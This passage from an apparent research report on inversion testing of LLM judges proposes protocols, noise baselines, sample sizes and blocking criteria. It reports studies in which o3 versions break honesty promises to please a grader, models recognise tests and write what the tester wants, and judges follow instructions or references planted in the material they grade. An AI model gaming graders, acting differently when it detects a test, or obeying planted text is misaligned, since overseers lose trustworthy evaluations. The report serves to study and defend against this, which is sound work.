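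*Poli-Bias* (2026) comes closer to a controlled reversal by placing different countries in legally equivalent scenarios and using control pairs as a baseline. Some of the unequal treatment it found took the form of refusals. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's grading rules and also records which side of an issue receives more refusals and caveats, which an overall rate of unequal treatment can't show.

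### Reversing what a model believes about its grader

The strictest reversal in a developer's own research tests the model being graded. A model that does what its grader rewards will behave the same as one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader and the developers agree. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

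The researchers then measured how often each copy broke an explicit promise of honesty to complete a coding task. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time after learning that the grader rewards task completion and 24% after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap in log-odds grew from about 0.75 to 4.2.

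An earlier version of the method, which changed beliefs about only one authority, did not work. Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please a known authority, and the results were about the same whichever authority the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favors a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership would want it too. When the documents gave two authorities opposite preferences, the test identified the right authority for all three models on short Python tasks.

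The starting rate was also needed to show that both sets of documents made the early o3 version break far fewer promises, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Comparing only the two copies would not have shown this.

### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a proposal that combines parts of these methods:

1. Before running anything, write down which verdicts should change and which should not.
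2. Have people confirm that each reversal has the intended effect on the right answer.
3. Test the scoring on two simple programs, one that always follows the label and one that always ignores it.
4. Run every item with the original label, the reversed label, a neutral label and no label, then repeat the run with the original label.
5. Record the probability of each verdict as well as the verdict itself.
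6. Report the results separately for items with weak and strong priors.

Testers should first specify who is entitled to set the label. Suppose a judge checks medical advice against a clinic's guideline. Its verdict should change when the clinic revises the guideline, but not when a patient's message claims the guideline has changed. The same sentence can therefore belong in a sensitivity test or an invariance test, depending on where it appears in the prompt.

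The third step takes minutes and catches errors in the metric, such as the faulty formula behind Krishna Kumar's "semantic override rate".

### Confirming that the right answer has changed

Models are poor at checking whether model-written edits have reversed a text's label. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five language models edit news articles, film reviews and pairs of sentences to change their true labels. Other models and 90 people then judged whether the edits had worked. Even the best type of model judge differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points in the share of edits it counted as successful.

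The models overcounted label changes in some cases and undercounted them in others. In one set of film reviews, edited by Qwen2.5-7B, people found that 62% of the labels had changed, while the same model's verdicts imply about 86%. For the sentence pairs, people found that every edit had changed the label, but the models missed between 14% and 62% of the changes. Judges that were unrelated to the editing model and had no extra training on the dataset came closest to people overall. Models that were accurate on the original texts were not necessarily good at this check.

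Invalid reversals make a good evaluator appear to follow its prior. If only 62% of the edited reviews have a new correct label, a perfect evaluator will change its verdict on only those 62%, and an experimenter who expects 100% will wrongly attribute the unchanged verdicts on the other 38% to the prior.

More than one person should check each item, because annotators can disagree. Those in *Truth or Twist?* agreed with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.55. Weng and colleagues required three people to agree that a rewritten policy had kept the same force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default decision and level of risk. Of the equivalent rewrites, 97% passed at the first attempt and the rest were rewritten. Agent logs need more work. In Dev and colleagues' study, a model edited 16 logs to break the rules and 16 to satisfy them. People had to correct 14 of the logs edited to break the rules,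 mainly because the model's safety training interfered with the edits, but only 2 of those edited to satisfy them.

Swapping two existing labels avoids editing errors, but it can still produce a contradictory item or leave the right answer unchanged, so these items need checking too.

### The conditions and what to record

The table shows the five runs for a judge that learns from graded examples and for one that compares texts by named authors.

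| Run | Graded examples | Authors' names |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Original "pass" and "fail" labels | Correct names |
| Inverted | "Pass" and "fail" swapped | Names swapped |
| Neutral label | "Group A" and "Group B" | "Author A" and "Author B" |
| No label | The same texts without labels | No names |
| Repeat | Original labels again | Correct names again |

Everything else should stay the same, including the order of the texts. Neutral labels can have effects of their own, as the placebo badges on summaries did, so the test should swap the labels A and B on half the items.

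Some models report the probability of each possible answer. Anthropic's Claude graders used these probabilities, but GPT-5 did not provide them, so Anthropic had to rely on the model's written answers. If a model does not provide probabilities, an experimenter can repeat each run and count the verdicts. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If the true frequency of a verdict is 90%, the estimate has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points.

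Unreadable answers should be counted separately. Gemini 3 Flash often gave verdicts in a broken format after Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy. Excluding those cases, the rewrites changed 7.6% more verdicts than repetition did. Counting every broken answer as a change raises the figure to 26.6%.

Sorting items by the strength of the prior, the last step of the protocol, makes evaluators comparable. Two judges can respond equally to a label and still have very different flip rates if one has a strong prior on more of the items. The prior comes from the no-label runs. An experimenter should use one set of these runs to sort the items and another for the calculations, because items that look extreme in one noisy set will usually look less extreme in the next.

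### Noise between identical runs

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured noise by having GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The average was 2.9% on 14 of the pairs and 23.6% on the other 15.

Yagubyan writes that about one in seven verdicts would change in a rerun, but two runs would differ more often than that because they can disagree in either direction. They would differ on about 6% of the stable pairs and up to about 36% of the unstable ones, or roughly 20% overall. The 20% figure is the right baseline for comparing one natural run with one inverted run. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers, so some of the variation may come from position bias. An inversion test can avoid that variation by keeping the order fixed.

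Setting the temperature to zero reduced the minority share to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Majority voting also helps. On average, eleven runs were enough to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, but for the less stable pairs even 50 runs did not reach that level. A team that plans to use a single verdict should test single verdicts, because voting would hide noise that the system will have in use.

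A stable average can also hide unstable verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts changed in a rerun, while the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The two models compared were closely matched, which makes such changes more likely. The overall result was also stable in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, where the judge picked the same winner in all ten reruns. This noise matters little for ranking models, but it matters a great deal in a safety review, where each verdict determines whether someone looks at a response.

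### A datasheet for judges

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every judge should come with a datasheet, as measuring instruments do. "Dark current" is the signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. For a judge, it is the share of cases in which it prefers one of two answers when both are empty or identical. The researchers then test the judge on pairs of equally good answers that are worded differently, shown in both orders, and on pairs in which one answer contains up to five more required points than the other.

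| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two empty or identical answers | 66.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Prefers one of two equally good answers | 100% | 99.2% | 25.8% |
| Chooses the same position after the equally good answers swap places | 96.7% | 53.3% | 8.3% |
| Finds the better answer when it has one more required point | 61% | 100% | 94% |

Reversing the order of two equally good answers shows a difference between two judges that otherwise look almost the same. Llama-3.1-8B nearly always chose the same position in both orders, whereas Qwen2.5-14B chose the same text in 45% of pairs.

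Usami and colleagues also told Qwen2.5-32B to declare a tie whenever two answers differed only in style or wording. It stopped preferring one of two equally good answers. But when one answer contained one more required point than the other, it picked the better answer only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and declared a tie in the remaining cases. A prompt that improves a judge's result on an invariance test can therefore make the judge less sensitive to differences in quality, so a datasheet should show both results for the same prompt. The proposed datasheet doesn't include tests with reversed references or criteria, but it could add them as further rows.

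### How many items a test needs

The number of items depends mostly on how far the flip rate rises above the noise. For a test with a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the approximate number per condition is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the flip rate after reversal and p₂ is the flip rate between identical runs. If p₁ is 14% and p₂ is 10%, the top line is 7.85 × (0.1204 + 0.09), or about 1.65. Dividing by 0.04² gives about 1,030 items.

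| Flip rate after reversal | Flip rate between identical runs | Items per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10% | 3,840 |
| 14% | 10% | 1,030 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 50% | 10% | 20 |

A sensitivity test can be small because most verdicts should change, but an invariance test needs many more items to detect a small excess of changed verdicts.

The formula assumes different items in each condition. Using the same items for both comparisons usually reduces the number needed, because close cases tend to change in both. If 5% of items change both after reversal and between identical runs, comparing 14% with 10% takes about 680 items instead of 1,030. Repeated runs of one item can't replace new items, because they show only how the evaluator treats that item.

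A pass also requires enough data. If an evaluator with no random variation keeps its verdict on all 60 items, the true rate at which it changes its verdict could still be almost 5%. With 10 items, it could be 26%.

### Tests that the evaluator recognises

Reversed labels often look artificial. A capable judge that sees an actor's name as the reference answer to a question about *The Jungle Book* may conclude that someone is testing it and then do what it thinks the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues give examples from models whose prompts stated a grader's preference. One treated the preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. GPT-5.5 also identified the setup as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer.

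That is one reason Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs through training instead of stating them in a prompt. Their method could be adapted to LLM judges, but it requires permission to train the model and uses about 20 million tokens of invented text for each copy. A cheaper approach is to mix plausible reversals into ordinary work and check whether the results differ from those on obviously artificial items.

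Reading the evaluator's reasoning can help but is not enough. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on training episodes in which Claude Opus 4.8 never mentioned a grader and the prompt gave no hint of one. A monitor of the model's internal activity still found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the episodes sampled. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded, and warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers similar reasoning, as well as political even-handedness and self-recognition bias.

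### Training to the test

Once a test becomes routine, developers may train on similar items. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses matched prompts on opposing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, to measure bias, and bases a training method for reducing it on the same idea. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) creates 3,240 new pairs of prompts with the same categories and task types as Anthropic's political test, then evaluates models with Anthropic's method. Such training may make models fairer in general, but a higher score on the same kind of item can't show that it did.

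*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* labels its training prompts with descriptions of the answer's perspective. As a control, it trains a comparison model with the same labels in random order. If both models improved equally, the meaning of the labels could not be the cause of the improvement.

Training on reversed labels could also teach an evaluator to follow whatever label appears, because that is the easiest thing to learn. The evaluator would then pass every sensitivity test, but it would also accept a wrong reference caused by a software bug or a false one that a candidate had written into its own answer.

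An experimenter can detect blind obedience by putting the same false reference in the operator's answer-key field in one version of a test and inside the candidate's answer in another. The judge should follow the reference in the first version if its instructions say so, and ignore it in the second. Developers who train on one kind of reversal should also keep another kind for testing, such as reversed criteria if the training used reversed references.

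### Which results should block an evaluator

There is no agreed standard for when a failed inversion test should keep an evaluator out of use. The table is a proposal, and it assumes that people have confirmed the items.

| Result | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| The evaluator often fails to apply a reference or criterion that it has clear instructions to follow | Block it for that task |
| An irrelevant label changes verdicts more often than repetition does, by more than a limit set in advance | Block it unless the label can be hidden |
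| An irrelevant label repeatedly changes "unsafe" to "safe" in a clear case | Block it as the only safety check, even if such cases are rare |
| The evaluator follows instructions or references planted in the material it is judging | Block it wherever outsiders can supply that material |
| The label changes the evaluator's confidence but not its verdict | Investigate, and test closer cases |
| The evaluator resists reversed labels only where its prior is strong or its instructions conflict | Investigate, and clarify the instructions |
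| Verdicts vary widely between identical runs | Investigate, and use voting or human review for close cases |
| The evaluator's reasoning mentions a test | Investigate, and repeat with more natural items |

The limit in the second row should depend on what the verdicts are for. Weng and colleagues chose 5 percentage points before their experiment. In a system that reviews 10,000 agent logs a day, that excess would mean about 500 additional changed verdicts a day. An evaluator should be blocked only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess is above the limit, and cleared only if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the limit, the test needs more items.

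A single combined score is a poor basis for these decisions. Weng and colleagues combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score between 0 and 1, and they rate GPT-5.6 Sol as "fragile" at 0.54. But equivalent rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than repetition did, and every change from the strict to the lenient policy went in the right direction. The model lost points only on a third component, the share of all changes that occurred in clear cases after an equivalent rewrite, which was 31%. In the main sample, half the cases were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent, so about 30% of changes would fall into this category if they occurred at random. The low score may therefore reflect random variation, which is a reason to collect repeated verdicts rather than ban the model.

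A pass applies only to the model version, prompt and policy tested. When Weng and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second safety policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from having the smallest excess among the four main judges to having the largest. A change to the policy or the model is therefore a reason to run the test again.
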